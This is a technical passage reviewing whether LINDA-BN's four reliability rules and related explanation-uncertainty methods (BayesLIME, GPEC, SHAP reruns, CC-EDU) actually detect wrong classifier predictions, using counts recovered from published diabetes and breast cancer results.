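The same problem arises when the copies are nearly unanimous. With the published score, 300 copies and four bins per feature, the penalty for an arrow between a feature and the class is 8.6 points. If six copies get the other label, an arrow can add at most 8.5 points before the penalty, and only when all six fall in the same bin. The search therefore leaves the class without arrows for any patient with a label share of 98% or more. A common-effect graph needs at least two arrows into the class, which together carry a penalty of 42.8 points. Such a graph can't outscore the empty one unless at least ten copies have the other label, even if the two features separate those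 ten perfectly from the rest. So under the method as described, the two conditions of rule 1 can hold together only when the label share is below about 97%.

The published results don't fit this strict reading. At a very small ε, 92% of diabetes patients fell under rule 1, though most of them should have had a constant class with no arrows into it. Moreira and colleagues also describe the breast cancer network as fully confident, although it has six arrows into the class. Either the software used a different score or it assigned patients to rules mainly by probability. The published algorithm doesn't settle this, because it returns the network and has no step that applies the rules.

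Three years later, four of the six people who developed LINDA-BN drew the opposite conclusion from much the same pattern. In *Through the looking glass*, Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2023) applied the method to transparent models such as decision trees and logistic regressions, where they could check an explanation against the model's workings. They measured a feature's impact by how much its value changed the network's probability for the predicted class. Where small changes to the input did not affect the prediction, that probability was the same or similar for many features. They write that a user "can have strong confidence" in such a prediction. They saw this most often with datasets on which the models gave high probabilities. If no feature changes the probability at all, the network meets the condition of rule 2, so the 2023 interpretation and the 2020 rule can't both be right.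 The 2023 interpretation fits the geometry, provided "confidence" means confidence that the prediction is stable.

### Local independence and error

The network describes a neighbourhood that extends only 0.1 in each direction, and in most places a good classifier's output should not change over such a small distance. Even a perfect classifier would give constant labels around every patient far enough from its boundary, and a strict application of rule 2 would reject all of those predictions. The original argument for rule 2 would make sense for a whole dataset, because a classifier whose output was unrelated to every feature across all patients would not be using their records, and nobody should rely on it.

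A simpler reason why independence can't imply an error is that a test patient's true diagnosis plays no part in building the classifier, the 300 copies or the network. Suppose someone corrects a clerical mistake in the test data, changing a patient's diagnosis from "diabetes" to "healthy". The prediction "diabetes" was right by the old record and is wrong by the new one, but the classifier, the copies and the network stay the same. No pattern in the network can therefore establish that a prediction is wrong, so the other three rules can't either. A pattern can at most occur more often with wrong predictions than with right ones, and finding out whether it does requires counting cases.

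There were almost no cases of rule 2. It never occurred on either dataset at the default ε. It appeared on the diabetes data only when ε exceeded 0.2, and it never appeared on the breast cancer data. Moreira and colleagues show one example, a diabetes patient with ε set to 0.25, whose prediction was indeed wrong. At that setting, each feature varies over an interval half as wide as its range, and a patient's age can change by 15 years in either direction.

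If unanimous copies go under rule 1, rule 2 covers only patients whose copies change class in a way the search can't connect to any feature. The classifier might be erratic in that area, which would be a real reason for distrust. But the dependence might also be too weak to justify an arrow, or lie entirely in a combination of features. For example, a patient might be at the centre of a checkerboard, where the label is "diabetes" if exactly one of glucose and body mass index is above her own value. Half the copies in every bin of either feature are then "diabetes", so neither feature is informative alone. Since the search adds one arrow at a time, it would typically add none, although the two features together determine the label completely.

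### Applying the rules to a patient

Rule 2 applies whatever the probability, and rules 3 and 4 apply whatever the graph, so rule 2 also overlaps with rules 3 and 4. For the checkerboard patient, the label share is one half and the graph has no arrows. Her prediction is incorrect under rule 2, but under rule 4 the clinician should examine the Markov blanket, which is empty.

The rules also have gaps. The invented patient with a label share of 92% had a single arrow between glucose and the class. Rule 1 requires the class to be a common effect, which needs at least two causes, so strictly she doesn't qualify. If one arrow from a feature into the class is enough, whether she qualifies depends on the arrow's direction, which is arbitrary. If the arrow runs from the class to glucose, no rule covers her unless 92% counts as much less than 1.

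Moreira and colleagues suggest that a graph with arrows running from the class to the features may indicate that the patient is close to the boundary. But such a graph can score better simply because its tables are smaller. The label share measures closeness more directly and doesn't depend on the arrows.

All of these overlaps and gaps disappear if the clinician first checks the label share against a stated cut-off and uses the graph only when the copies disagree. The graph then has a limited but sensible use, suggesting which measurements could have tipped the prediction. If the only arrow connects the class to glucose, repeating the glucose test is an obvious next step.

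Under the published advice for rules 3 and 4, the user should also judge whether the relationships justify the class. This could expose a classifier that relies on something absurd, but it helps less with an ordinary borderline patient, because depending on glucose near a glucose threshold is medically reasonable whether or not she has diabetes. Velmurugan and colleagues also found that LINDA-BN's network can't always distinguish the most important features from the least important, and they advise against using it to rank features. Some of that difficulty came from stable neighbourhoods, where there is little to rank, so the arrows may be more informative when the copies disagree, though they did not test that separately.

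The table lists the published conditions and their geometric meaning. The last column follows from the geometry and differs from the published advice, most of all for rule 2.

| Rule | Published condition | Geometric meaning | What a clinician could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. High confidence | The class is a common effect of the features, and the predicted class has a probability near 1 | Few or no copies cross a boundary | Treat the prediction as stable, and look up how often stable predictions of this classifier are wrong |
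| 2. Unreliable | The class is independent of all features | Either almost no copies cross a boundary, or they cross it in a pattern the search can't detect | Check the label share: if it is near 1, proceed as for rule 1; if not, order another test, since the graph can't show which measurement matters |
| 3. Contrast effect | The network favours the opposite class | The boundary bends around the patient, or she is so close to it that chance or the limits of a feature decide the majority | Check that at least 168 of 300 copies oppose the prediction and that those copies are medically possible, then seek independent evidence |
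| 4. Uncertainty | The network favours the predicted class, with a probability much less than 1 | A boundary runs through the neighbourhood, at a distance of about ε(2s − 1) if it is a single threshold and the label share is s | Repeat the measurements connected to the class, and ask whether ordinary measurement error could change the result |

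## How well the four rules find wrong predictions, and why

The only published test of the four rules seems to be the one in the original paper. Moreira and colleagues ran LINDA-BN with an ε of 0.1 on the training and test patients for both of their networks, and recorded which rule each prediction fell under. The diabetes network was 73.8% accurate and the breast cancer network 98.4%.

The paper reports the results as shares within four groups. For diabetes, these are true positives (correct "diabetes" outputs), true negatives (correct "healthy" outputs), false positives (healthy patients labelled "diabetes") and false negatives (patients with diabetes labelled "healthy"). For example, 11.9% of the false positives in the training set fell under rule 3. But a clinician who sees a verdict doesn't know which group her patient is in, so she needs to know how often predictions with that verdict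 are wrong. That depends on the group sizes, which the paper doesn't give.

### Recovering the counts

The group sizes can be inferred from the fractions. For true positives in the diabetes training set, the shares under rules 1, 3 and 4 are 0.8662, 0.0828 and 0.0509. The smallest group that fits all three is 157 patients, with counts of 136, 13 and 8. The same reasoning gives 127 true negatives, 59 false positives and 31 false negatives. That makes 188 patients with diabetes and 186 without, which is plausible because Moreira and colleagues balanced the two classes. All the counts below are inferred from rounded fractions in the same way.

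| Verdict (diabetes, training set) | Correct "diabetes" | Correct "healthy" | Wrong "diabetes" | Wrong "healthy" | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1, high confidence | 136 | 115 | 45 | 23 | 319 | 21% |
| Rule 2, unreliable | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Rule 3, contrast effect | 13 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 24 | 38% |
| Rule 4, uncertainty | 8 | 10 | 7 | 6 | 31 | 42% |
| All | 157 | 127 | 59 | 31 | 374 | 24% |

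Rules 3 and 4 together flag 55 predictions, of which 22 (40%) are wrong. The base error rate is 24%, so a flagged prediction is about 1.7 times as likely to be wrong as an average one. Flagging 55 predictions at random would catch about 13 errors, and the chance of catching 22 or more is well under 1%. The signal is therefore real but weak. The flags miss 68 of the 90 errors, about three quarters, and their Matthews correlation is only 0.15.

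The high-confidence verdict is not very reassuring either. Rule 1 gives this verdict to 319 predictions, and 68 of them (21%) are wrong, compared with 24% of all the network's predictions. Among "diabetes" predictions with this verdict, 45 of 181 (25%) are wrong, which is slightly worse than the network's average. The network missed diabetes in 31 patients, and 23 of those predictions received the high-confidence verdict.

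Balancing the classes changes these rates a little. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) reports that 35% of patients in the full dataset have diabetes. Reweighting the counts to that share raises the error rate to 44% among flagged predictions and 26% overall, so the ratio between them is still about 1.7.

In the training set, 15 of the 24 predictions under rule 3 were correct, as were 18 of the 31 under rule 4. These counts don't support the conclusion by Moreira and colleagues that rules 3 and 4 "majorly coincide with misclassifications". Rule 3 applied to 10% of errors and 5% of correct predictions, but correct predictions outnumbered errors by more than three to one, so most of the predictions under rule 3 were still correct.

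The diabetes test set is smaller, and the paper rounds some of its shares to two decimals. The shares are consistent with 80 patients, 40 with diabetes and 40 without, and with the network getting 59 right, which matches the reported accuracy of 73.75%. If these counts are right, the rules flag 16 predictions, of which 7 are wrong (44%, compared with 26% overall). Flagging 16 predictions at random would catch at least 7 wrong ones about one time in 13, so this test set alone is weak evidence that the rules find wrong predictions.

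Nearly all of the test-set benefit comes from rule 4, where 5 of 8 predictions are wrong. Under rule 3, only 2 of 8 are wrong, which is no better than chance. The fractions are also consistent with half as many false positives, in which case 1 of 7 predictions under rule 3 would be wrong. Either way, most of the predictions that the surrogate contradicted were correct.

The breast cancer results are mixed. In the training set, the flags caught five of the six false negatives, and 5 of the 23 flagged predictions (22%) were wrong. All the false positives fell under rule 1, but this is reported only as a share of 100%, so the number of false positives and the base error rate are unknown. For the base error rate to reach 22%, the network would have to have made about 73 false positives and been only 78% accurate on its training data, which is very unlikely for a network with 98.4% accuracy. The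 flags therefore almost certainly beat chance here, and probably by a larger factor than on the diabetes data.

This success did not carry over to the test set. There were no false negatives there, every false positive fell under rule 1, and the only flagged predictions were true negatives, about 6 of 35. The rules therefore missed every error, and every flag was a false alarm. At 98.4% accuracy there was probably only one error, so this is weak evidence of how many errors the rules would catch in a larger sample. The paper's text also conflicts with its table. The text puts all the correct breast cancer predictions under rule 1, but the table puts 12% of the true negatives in the training set and 17% in the test set under rules 3 and 4.

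### Predictions that the surrogate contradicts

Rule 3 is a prompt for the clinician to consider the opposite diagnosis. Across all four sets of patients, the surrogate's favoured class differed from the network's prediction in about 49 cases, and the network was right in 34 of them. Switching to the surrogate's class in these cases would have corrected 15 errors but introduced 34 new ones, reducing accuracy in every set.

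The contradicted outputs also fall mostly in one class. In the diabetes data, 28 of the 32 were "diabetes", and in the breast cancer data, all 17 were negative. This is probably because one class fills most of the space that the copies reach. If rule 3 mainly detected patients on an irregular boundary, there would be no obvious reason for this imbalance.

Moreira and colleagues interpret the correct predictions under rule 3 differently. They suggest that these patients lie near the boundary and that the network may not have classified them using the appropriate feature values. That could be true of some patients, but under this interpretation a contradicted prediction supports the rule whether it is right or wrong, so counting errors could never refute the rule. Showing that the network was right for a bad reason would require separate evidence, such as a medically absurd dependence in the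 graph.

### Later studies

All these counts come from the 2020 preprint, and the figures in the journal version by Moreira and colleagues may differ. No independent group appears to have repeated the test. Velmurugan and colleagues did not count wrong predictions by rule in their 2023 study.

In *An optimized Belief-Rule-Based (BRB) approach*, Nimmy, Hussain and colleagues (2023) proposed a rival to LINDA-BN that uses if-then rules with degrees of belief attached. They modified LINDA-BN to handle data that change over time, then compared the two methods on an industrial maintenance problem, in which a program sorts the risk of machine failure into four classes using 23 features over 50 time periods. This comparison also measured something other than how well the four rules find wrong predictions.

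In two of their tests, Nimmy and colleagues checked how stable LINDA-BN's output is. When they reordered the features, the influence values of "stability" (94.2%) and "workload" (92.4%) swapped. Kitson and Constantinou found, using known networks, that column order can have this kind of effect on hill climbing. When Nimmy and colleagues left out "pressure", the influence of "trapping" rose from 74.7% to 84.1%. They treat this change as a defect, although a surrogate fitted to fewer features can reasonably produce different results.

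The researchers also scored five methods against a checklist of 18 requirements, such as transparency, bias mitigation and the ability to show all features. By their own judgement, their method met the most. None of the requirements measures how many wrong predictions a method catches. The study is a reason to be careful with LINDA-BN's graph, but it is not evidence about the reliability rules.

### Errors far from the boundary

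The rules miss most errors because LINDA-BN never uses true diagnoses. It can detect that a patient is close to the classifier's boundary, but not that the boundary is in the wrong place. At best, the label share sorts records into groups in which errors are more or less common.

When a classifier has the best possible boundary, at most half of the predictions that any signal flags will be wrong on average. Such a classifier always outputs the more likely class. If a patient with record x has diabetes with probability η(x), the classifier's probability of error on that record is the smaller of η(x) and 1 − η(x), which is never above one half. Most of a rule's flags can be errors only if the classifier's boundary is in the wrong place for those patients. By this standard, the 40% precision in the diabetes training set is quite good, and the low recall is the bigger problem.

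Some errors lie near the boundary. If two patients have identical records but only one has diabetes, any classifier must be wrong about one of them. Such overlap is greatest where η(x) is close to one half, which is where a well-trained classifier's boundary lies. *RAT*, a 2025 paper on detecting misclassified inputs, reports supporting evidence from all three neural network architectures it examined. Misclassified inputs generally had a smaller robust radius (the distance an input can move before its predicted class changes) than correctly classified inputs.

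Overlap can also extend well beyond ε. If the probability of diabetes rises slowly with glucose, a patient 0.15 above the threshold may still have a 30% chance of being healthy, even though all her copies get the label "diabetes". Such overlap is a plausible reason for the 21% error rate under rule 1, since eight measurements may not be enough to determine who has diabetes. The published shares don't separate errors caused by overlap from those caused by a misplaced boundary.

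An invented example shows the effect of a misplaced boundary. Suppose diabetes begins at a scaled glucose of 0.60, but the classifier switches at 0.40, and patients are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Everyone between 0.40 and 0.60 gets a wrong prediction, so the base error rate is 20%. With an ε of 0.1, only patients between 0.30 and 0.50 have copies that disagree. Flagging all of them gives a precision of 50% and a recall of 50%. A patient at 0.55 has a wrong prediction but a label share of 100%. If the classifier's threshold moved to 0.30, the error rate would rise to 30%, but the flags would catch only a third of the errors. As the boundary moves further from its correct position, the flags miss a larger share of the errors because the copies of those patients all agree.

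In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, retinal models assigned eye scans to four classes. They kept the same class for 91% to 94% of slightly altered copies, but only 57% to 66% of their predictions were correct. (One of the six alterations, a two-degree rotation, left these small images unchanged, which slightly inflates the consistency figures.) Normal scans made up 47% of the training data and the rarest class 8%, so the models learned boundaries that favoured the common classes. The test set had equal numbers of each class. Correcting for the difference in class shares closed about 40% of the gap between accuracy and average consistency. The correction requires knowing how common each class is in the new data, which a clinician can't learn by perturbing one scan.

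### Label share and maximum class probability

Even for errors near the boundary, LINDA-BN may be measuring something the classifier already reports. For a logistic model, this is provable. Such a model computes a score z = w₁x₁ + … + wₖxₖ + b from the features and converts it into a probability of diabetes, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). It outputs "diabetes" if z is positive and "healthy" if z is negative. Write m for the size of the score without its sign. The maximum class probability is then

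1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

which rises with m.

In a perturbed copy, each feature changes by a random amount uᵢ between −ε and ε, so the score changes by T = w₁u₁ + … + wₖuₖ. The distribution of T is the same for every patient, and it is symmetric around zero. A copy of a "diabetes" patient keeps its class if T is greater than −m, and a copy of a "healthy" patient keeps its class if T is less than m. By symmetry these two events are equally likely, so for either kind of patient

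label share = P(T < m)

The label share also rises with m, from one half at m = 0 to 1 at m = ε(|w₁| + … + |wₖ|). Both numbers increase with m, so they rank patients in the same order, except that the label share stops at 100% and patients beyond that point are tied. The proof assumes unlimited copies and no cut-off at the ends of a feature's range. With 300 copies, sampling error can only add random changes to the order.

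As an invented example, take a model with one feature, a weight of 10 and the default ε of 0.1:

| Maximum class probability | m | Label share |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 60% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 70% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 92% |
| 75% | 1.10 | 100% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 100% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 100% |

Every patient with a maximum class probability of at least 73% gets a label share of 100%. If the model is calibrated, the prediction for a patient at exactly 73% has a 27% chance of being wrong. LINDA-BN would treat this patient the same as one whose prediction has a 1% chance of being wrong. The 300 extra queries produce a noisier version of the maximum class probability, which the model already outputs.

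For a neural network, the equivalence is only approximate because the score is steeper in some places than in others. Two patients with the same probability can have different label shares if small changes to the record move the score more for one than for the other. The label share could therefore help find wrong predictions better than the probability alone, but only if the score is steeper around wrong predictions than around correct ones with the same probability.

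*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* tests this for image classifiers. It proves that altering an image can change the predicted class only if the gap between the top two scores is at most √2 times the size of the resulting change in the network's scores. The original prediction already gives the gap, so the altered copies can add information about errors only through the size of that change. Among images with about the same gap, the size of the change separated correct from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 51.5%, barely better than chance.

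The direct comparison gave the same result. Across 16 combinations of network and dataset, the label share had an average AUROC of 70.0% for detecting errors, compared with 87.6% for the maximum class probability. Among predictions with a probability of at least 90%, where a second signal would be most useful, the label share's AUROC was 50.8%. Adding the label share to a statistical model that already used the probability and the gap improved the AUROC by 0.001.

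The label share may have scored low partly because the test used only six copies per image. Six copies allow only seven possible values, so many predictions tie, and LINDA-BN's 300 copies would separate more of them. The comparison at a fixed gap avoids this problem because it uses the size of the change, which is continuous, but it still found almost nothing. Images also differ from patient records, so the result is not conclusive for LINDA-BN.

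The exceptions arise when the probability itself is misleading. Consistency scores distinguished adversarial images from clean ones with an AUROC of 83%. The maximum class probability reached only 37%, which is worse than guessing, because the attack made the network more confident. The scores also helped with some kinds of image noise, but the gain did not transfer to types of distribution shift missing from the data used to fit the detector. A clinic has little reason to expect attackers to alter glucose readings, but its equipment could be faulty.

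Moreira and colleagues did not compare their rules with the maximum class probability, even though both of their neural networks end in a softmax layer, which produces class probabilities. They compared individual LINDA-BN networks with explanations from LIME and from SHAP, which splits a prediction into a sum of contributions from the features. They found it hard to tell from LIME or SHAP that a prediction was a misclassification. This comparison is weak because both methods are designed to show which features mattered, not whether the prediction was wrong.

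The missing test would be easy to run on the diabetes training set by flagging the 55 patients with the lowest maximum class probability and counting the errors among them. If there were 22 or more errors, the surrogate would have added nothing as an error detector. Publishing each patient's label share would also let readers draw an accuracy-rejection curve, of which the existing table gives only one point.

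LINDA-BN compares better when the black box returns only a class label, because the label share then gives a rough estimate of the hidden probability, using 300 queries.

### Surrogates scored against true outcomes

A drop in fidelity might seem to be another sign of error, because the black box may be doing something odd where a simple surrogate suddenly stops matching it. Eshbaugh has results that can test this idea. He also found that a surrogate with a fidelity of 0.92 can miss what makes a network accurate.

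In his house-price experiment, the linear surrogate's fidelity dropped from about 0.65 to 0.29 in the bottom tenth of the income range, but not in the top tenth. The network's typical error was 0.519 in the middle, 0.548 in the bottom tenth and 0.927 in the top tenth. A warning based on low fidelity would therefore have flagged the bottom tenth, where the error was only 6% larger than in the middle, and missed the top tenth, where it was 79% larger.

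He also trained a network on the curve x·sin(x) with some noise. The network accounted for 98% of the variation in the true values, while the linear surrogate accounted for none of the variation in the network's outputs. Fidelity was low only because the curve wasn't a straight line. Both experiments involved predicting quantities instead of classes and used one surrogate for a whole dataset, so the figures don't carry over to LINDA-BN. A local surrogate would follow the curve much more closely, but it would follow the network just as closely where the network was wrong.

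Surrogates do not always lose so much. Selbæk and Hammer turned explanations into predictors and scored them on held-out data from 13 datasets, including the diabetes data. For SHAP, they computed each feature's contribution for many training cases, sorted the cases into 20 bins by the feature's value, and averaged the contributions within each bin to get one curve per feature. To predict a new case, they read each feature's contribution off its curve and added the contributions, with no further fitting.

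They then measured how well each predictor ranked cases by their true class, using AUROC and averaging over the classification datasets and four types of black box:

| Predictor | AUROC for the true class |
|---|---|
| Black box | 91.7% |
| Additive curves fitted directly to the true labels | 90.0% |
| Curves from SHAP | 89.5% |
| Linear model fitted directly to the true labels | 88.3% |
| Curves from LIME | 84.5% |

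The SHAP curves lost only 2.2 percentage points compared with the black box. The LIME curves did worse than a plain linear model, which resembles Eshbaugh's insurance result. So the loss depends heavily on the surrogate. A sum of flexible curves can keep most of what a black box has learned about the true classes, but straight lines may not. Most of what the SHAP curves leave out is interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another.

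A small average loss doesn't show which predictions are wrong. The curves contain information about true outcomes only because the black box learned from true labels, so a faithful curve also reproduces anything false that the black box learned.

Disagreement between the two could nevertheless be a useful flag. With two classes, whenever a surrogate and a black box disagree, exactly one of them is right. If they disagree on a share d of cases and the black box is more accurate overall by g, then the black box is wrong in a fraction

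(d − g) / (2d)

of the disagreements. Suppose the black box is 90% accurate, the surrogate is 88% accurate, and they disagree on 10% of cases. The black box is then wrong in 40% of the disagreements, four times its base error rate. This precision would hold up only if the surrogate were nearly as accurate as the black box. If the gap grew to 8 percentage points with the same amount of disagreement, precision would fall to 10%, which is what random flags would achieve.

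Selbæk and Hammer did not count disagreements, and AUROC doesn't determine accuracy, so their results can't provide values for d and g. In the invented example, the black box makes 10 errors in every 100 predictions, and disagreement catches 4 of them. It misses the other 6 because the surrogate makes the same mistakes as the black box. Better curves would not remove this limit, and a more faithful surrogate would share more of the black box's mistakes. Catching these shared mistakes requires information about true outcomes that the black box hasn't already learned, such as a record of its past errors.

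## Uncertainty about the explanation compared with uncertainty about the prediction

A probabilistic surrogate can also come with a measure of how uncertain its explanation is. A clinician might read that a patient's glucose adds 0.30 to the predicted probability of diabetes, plus or minus 0.05. The glucose weight probably lies within that range, but the range doesn't measure how likely the patient is to have diabetes. Calibrated Explanations, the method behind *Fast Calibrated Explanations* (2024), puts one interval around the predicted probability and separate intervals around the feature weights. Many tools give only the weights, and a user may take a wide interval on a weight as a warning about the prediction.

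### Bayesian versions of LIME and SHAP

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, turned LIME and SHAP into Bayesian models. In their analysis, each perturbed copy z is a list of ones and zeros, where zⱼ is 1 if the copy keeps the patient's own value of feature j and 0 if it doesn't. The black box returns a probability y for each copy, and the surrogate is a linear model with an error term:

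y = φ₁z₁ + … + φ_d z_d + ε, with ε ~ N(0, σ²/π(z))

Here φⱼ is the weight of feature j, and π(z) is the copy's proximity to the patient. Dividing by π(z) lets the model miss distant copies by more than close ones. The prior puts the weights around zero with variance σ², and σ² has a nearly uninformative prior of its own. After N copies, the posterior distribution of the weights, for a given σ², is

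φ ~ N(φ̂, σ²V), where V = (ZᵀΠZ + I)⁻¹ and φ̂ = VZᵀΠy

Z contains the copies, one per row, Π is a diagonal matrix of their proximities, and y lists the black box's outputs. The centre φ̂ equals the weights that ordinary LIME gives with the same proximities. BayesLIME therefore leaves the explanation unchanged and adds a 95% credible interval for each weight, a range that contains the weight with 95% posterior probability. BayesSHAP differs only in the proximities. With eight features, it counts a copy that keeps one or seven of the patient's values 20 times as much as one that keeps four.

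If each copy keeps each feature with probability one half, the interval extends on either side of φ̂ by about

1.96 × 2s / √(π̄N)

where π̄ is the average proximity and s is the typical gap between the black box's outputs and the linear fit. Using four times as many copies halves the interval. Slack and colleagues show this for one defendant in COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending. With 100 copies the intervals overlapped, so it was unclear which feature mattered most, but with 2,000 copies one feature was clearly ahead.

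The formula also gives the number of copies needed for a chosen precision. The paper calls this precision the width of the interval, but its derivation uses half the width. If all copies count equally, estimating a weight to within 0.01 takes about 380 copies when s is 0.05 and about 9,600 when s is 0.25.

Using more copies reduces only the sampling error. Slack and colleagues prove that as the number of copies N grows, the uncertainty about the weights goes to zero, while the error term converges to the bias of the linear model. If the black box's output curves sharply near the patient, a linear explanation can have a very narrow interval and still describe the black box badly. They score this misfit separately, using the posterior density of a zero error, which is roughly 0.4/s.

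Since s also appears in the interval formula, ranking patients by interval width at a fixed number of copies mostly ranks them by local misfit, which is another measure of fidelity. In Eshbaugh's house-price experiment, low fidelity pointed to the wrong end of the income range.

The intervals accurately describe uncertainty about the explanation. With 100 copies, BayesLIME's 95% intervals contained the weight computed from 10,000 copies between 91% and 97% of the time, depending on the dataset, and BayesSHAP's did so between 88% and 98% of the time. But this coverage had little to do with the classifier's accuracy. On a German credit dataset, the random forest got 27.5% of its test predictions wrong, yet BayesLIME's intervals had 96.9% coverage. On handwritten digits, where the network got 0.8% wrong, coverage was between 95% and 97%. A user study with 31 people also doesn't show whether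 interval width is related to errors, because it used only images that the network had classified correctly.

### A narrow interval around a wrong prediction

In this invented example, all copies count equally and the classifier gives both patients a 90% probability of diabetes:

| | Patient E | Patient F |
|---|---|---|
| True state | healthy | diabetes |
| Typical gap s between classifier and linear fit | 0.05 | 0.25 |
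| Copies | 2,000 | 100 |
| Weight of glucose, with 95% interval | 0.30 ± 0.004 | 0.08 ± 0.10 |
| Prediction | wrong | right |

Around Patient E, the classifier's output is almost exactly a weighted sum of the features, so the surrogate estimates the weights precisely. But the classifier learned the wrong threshold for glucose, so the narrow interval precisely describes a mistake. Around Patient F, the output depends on a combination of high glucose and high body mass index. The classifier learned this combination correctly, but the linear surrogate can't represent it, so the interval for glucose includes zero.

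Part of the difference comes from the number of copies. With 2,000 copies for Patient F as well, her interval would shrink to ± 0.022, but it would still be five times as wide as Patient E's, even though hers is the correct prediction. The clinician can narrow either interval by running more queries, but this doesn't change either diagnosis.

### Explanations that change between runs

A credible interval accounts only for the sources of variation in its model. Poyiadzi and colleagues fitted 500 surrogates at each of many neighbourhood sizes, which let them plot how much a weight varied at each size. They also saw the weight change sign between wide and narrow neighbourhoods, and an interval computed at a single size would not reflect that change.

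SHAP explanations can also vary with the sample of background records, which SHAP uses to fill in a feature when computing what the classifier would predict without it. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, reran SHAP with the trained classifier and the input held fixed, using 100 background records per run. For a neural network trained on diabetes data, the three highest-ranked features differed substantially in 30% of the comparisons between runs, where "substantially" means by more than in the mildest version of a baseline that shuffles rankings at random. But the top feature kept first place in about 96–97% of runs.

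The prediction never changed in these reruns, so it was either right in every run or wrong in every run, and the variation between one patient's runs can't show which. Variation could still be informative if wrong predictions had more variable explanations on average, but Hwang and colleagues looked at the classifier's confidence, not at its errors. Explanations generally varied more when the predicted probability was near one half. On a large credit dataset, however, several classifiers' explanations varied more for confident predictions. A likely reason is that slight fluctuations can reorder the weights when they are all small and close together.

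A stable explanation isn't necessarily a good one either. Replacing the background sample with a few cluster averages made the reruns agree much more closely. But for a decision tree on the credit data, 89% of the resulting explanations had top three features that differed substantially from those found with the full background data, compared with 6% for plain random samples.

Madaan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods*, found that explanations are unstable mainly for some inputs. On the diabetes data, about 69% of the inputs they tested had LIME explanations that barely changed between runs, while the rest formed a separate group with clearly higher uncertainty. They attribute the difference to the nearest part of the decision boundary.

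### Explanations near a complicated boundary

Two patients with similar records can get very different explanations if the boundary between them is jagged. Rerunning the explainer on one of them may not reveal this, since each explanation can be perfectly repeatable. Hill, Masoomi and colleagues (2022), in *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers*, designed a method called GPEC that widens the uncertainty in such places:

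1. Find points on the decision boundary, where the classifier gives 50%.
2. Measure the distance between each pair of points along the boundary, d, and convert it into a similarity, exp(−λd). A winding boundary makes the path longer and the similarity lower.
3. Define the similarity k of two patients as the average similarity of the boundary points near one patient to those near the other.
4. Fit a Gaussian process, a model that predicts a value for a new case from similar known cases, to the explanations of known patients.

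For a new patient x*, the variance of each feature's weight is

V(x*) = k(x*, x*) − k*ᵀ(K + D)⁻¹k*

where k* contains her similarities to the known patients, K contains their similarities to one another, and D is a diagonal matrix with the sampling variance of their explanations. Known patients with similar surroundings reduce the variance. If the boundary near her is complicated, few of them count as similar and the variance stays high. D can come from BayesLIME or BayesSHAP, so the method combines sampling error with the shape of the boundary.

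Hill and colleagues tested this by simplifying classifiers and checking whether the uncertainty fell. On German credit data, a penalty on large decision trees cut GPEC's average uncertainty from 2.67 to 0.25, while BayesSHAP's barely changed (0.019 to 0.018). The effect was much smaller on a dataset of colour photographs, where GPEC's average fell from 0.029 to 0.028 under one of the two simplification methods.

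None of their experiments compares the uncertainty with actual prediction errors, and no later study appears to have done so. They had the data for such a comparison in a case study, where they trained a diabetes classifier on survey records of 3,329 people and sorted the explanations into low, medium and high uncertainty. They suggest investigating the uncertain ones further, for example those for people with two to four overnight hospital stays, but they don't report how often the predictions in each group were wrong. The nearest evidence concerns the size of an explanation rather than its uncertainty. In *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024), size was about as good as the maximum class probability at detecting wrong predictions on two image datasets.

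A jagged boundary can be a sign of overfitting, which gives some reason to expect a link between uncertainty about the explanation and uncertainty about the prediction. Earlier research cited by Hill and colleagues associates complex boundaries with higher error on new data, but it compares whole classifiers, not patients assessed by the same classifier. The link also fails when a simple boundary is in the wrong place.

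### Rules that contradict each other

Some local surrogates produce an if-then rule for each patient. The rules for two neighbouring patients can each fit their own surroundings but assign opposite classes to a third patient whom both rules cover. *Quantifying and Mitigating Epistemic Uncertainty in Local Rule-Based Explanations* (Bobek and Mozolewski, 2026) proposes a measure of such contradictions, called CC-EDU.

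Let Cᵢ be the set of records that patient i's rule Rᵢ covers. The overlap of two rules is the number of records that both cover divided by the number that at least one covers, counting only the k nearest neighbours of patient i. Two rules contradict each other if they assign different classes and their overlap reaches a threshold, which was 1% in the benchmark tests. The score for a rule is

CC-EDU(Rᵢ) = (1/k) × Σⱼ contradict(Rᵢ, Rⱼ) × overlap(Rᵢ, Rⱼ) × (0.5 + 0.3F + 0.2P)

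The sum runs over the k neighbours, and "contradict" is 1 or 0. F measures how many features the two rules share, and P depends on the rules' confidence.

For example, suppose a patient has 20 neighbours. Her rule, "if glucose is high, then diabetes", covers 12 of them. A neighbour's rule, "if body mass index is low, then healthy", covers eight, including four that hers also covers. Together the rules cover 16 neighbours, so their overlap is 4/16, or 0.25. The rules share no features, and if P is also zero, the pair contributes 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. If three of the 20 neighbours have this second rule and the others agree with her rule, her score is 3 × 0.125 / 20, or about 0.019.

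Bobek and Mozolewski narrow the rules to reduce contradictions. They fit a one-question decision tree to the records that two rules dispute and add its condition to the overly general rule, provided the rule still covers the patient it explains. They tested this on six public datasets (breast cancer, irises, wine, credit, sonar signals and diabetes) with 1,350 combinations of dataset, neighbourhood size and explainer setting. Narrowing the rules reduced the average score by 10.6%, with reductions ranging from 5.7% on sonar to 13.5% on irises. On diabetes, the average score fell from 0.0245 to 0.0217.

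Narrowing a rule can sometimes raise the score, although they argue that it never can. Suppose a rule covers ten neighbours and a contradicting rule covers four of those ten, so the overlap is 0.4. If the new condition removes one disputed record and five undisputed ones, the overlap rises to 3/5, or 0.6. The 10.6% is therefore an experimental result rather than a mathematical certainty, but it is modest for a procedure designed to lower this score.

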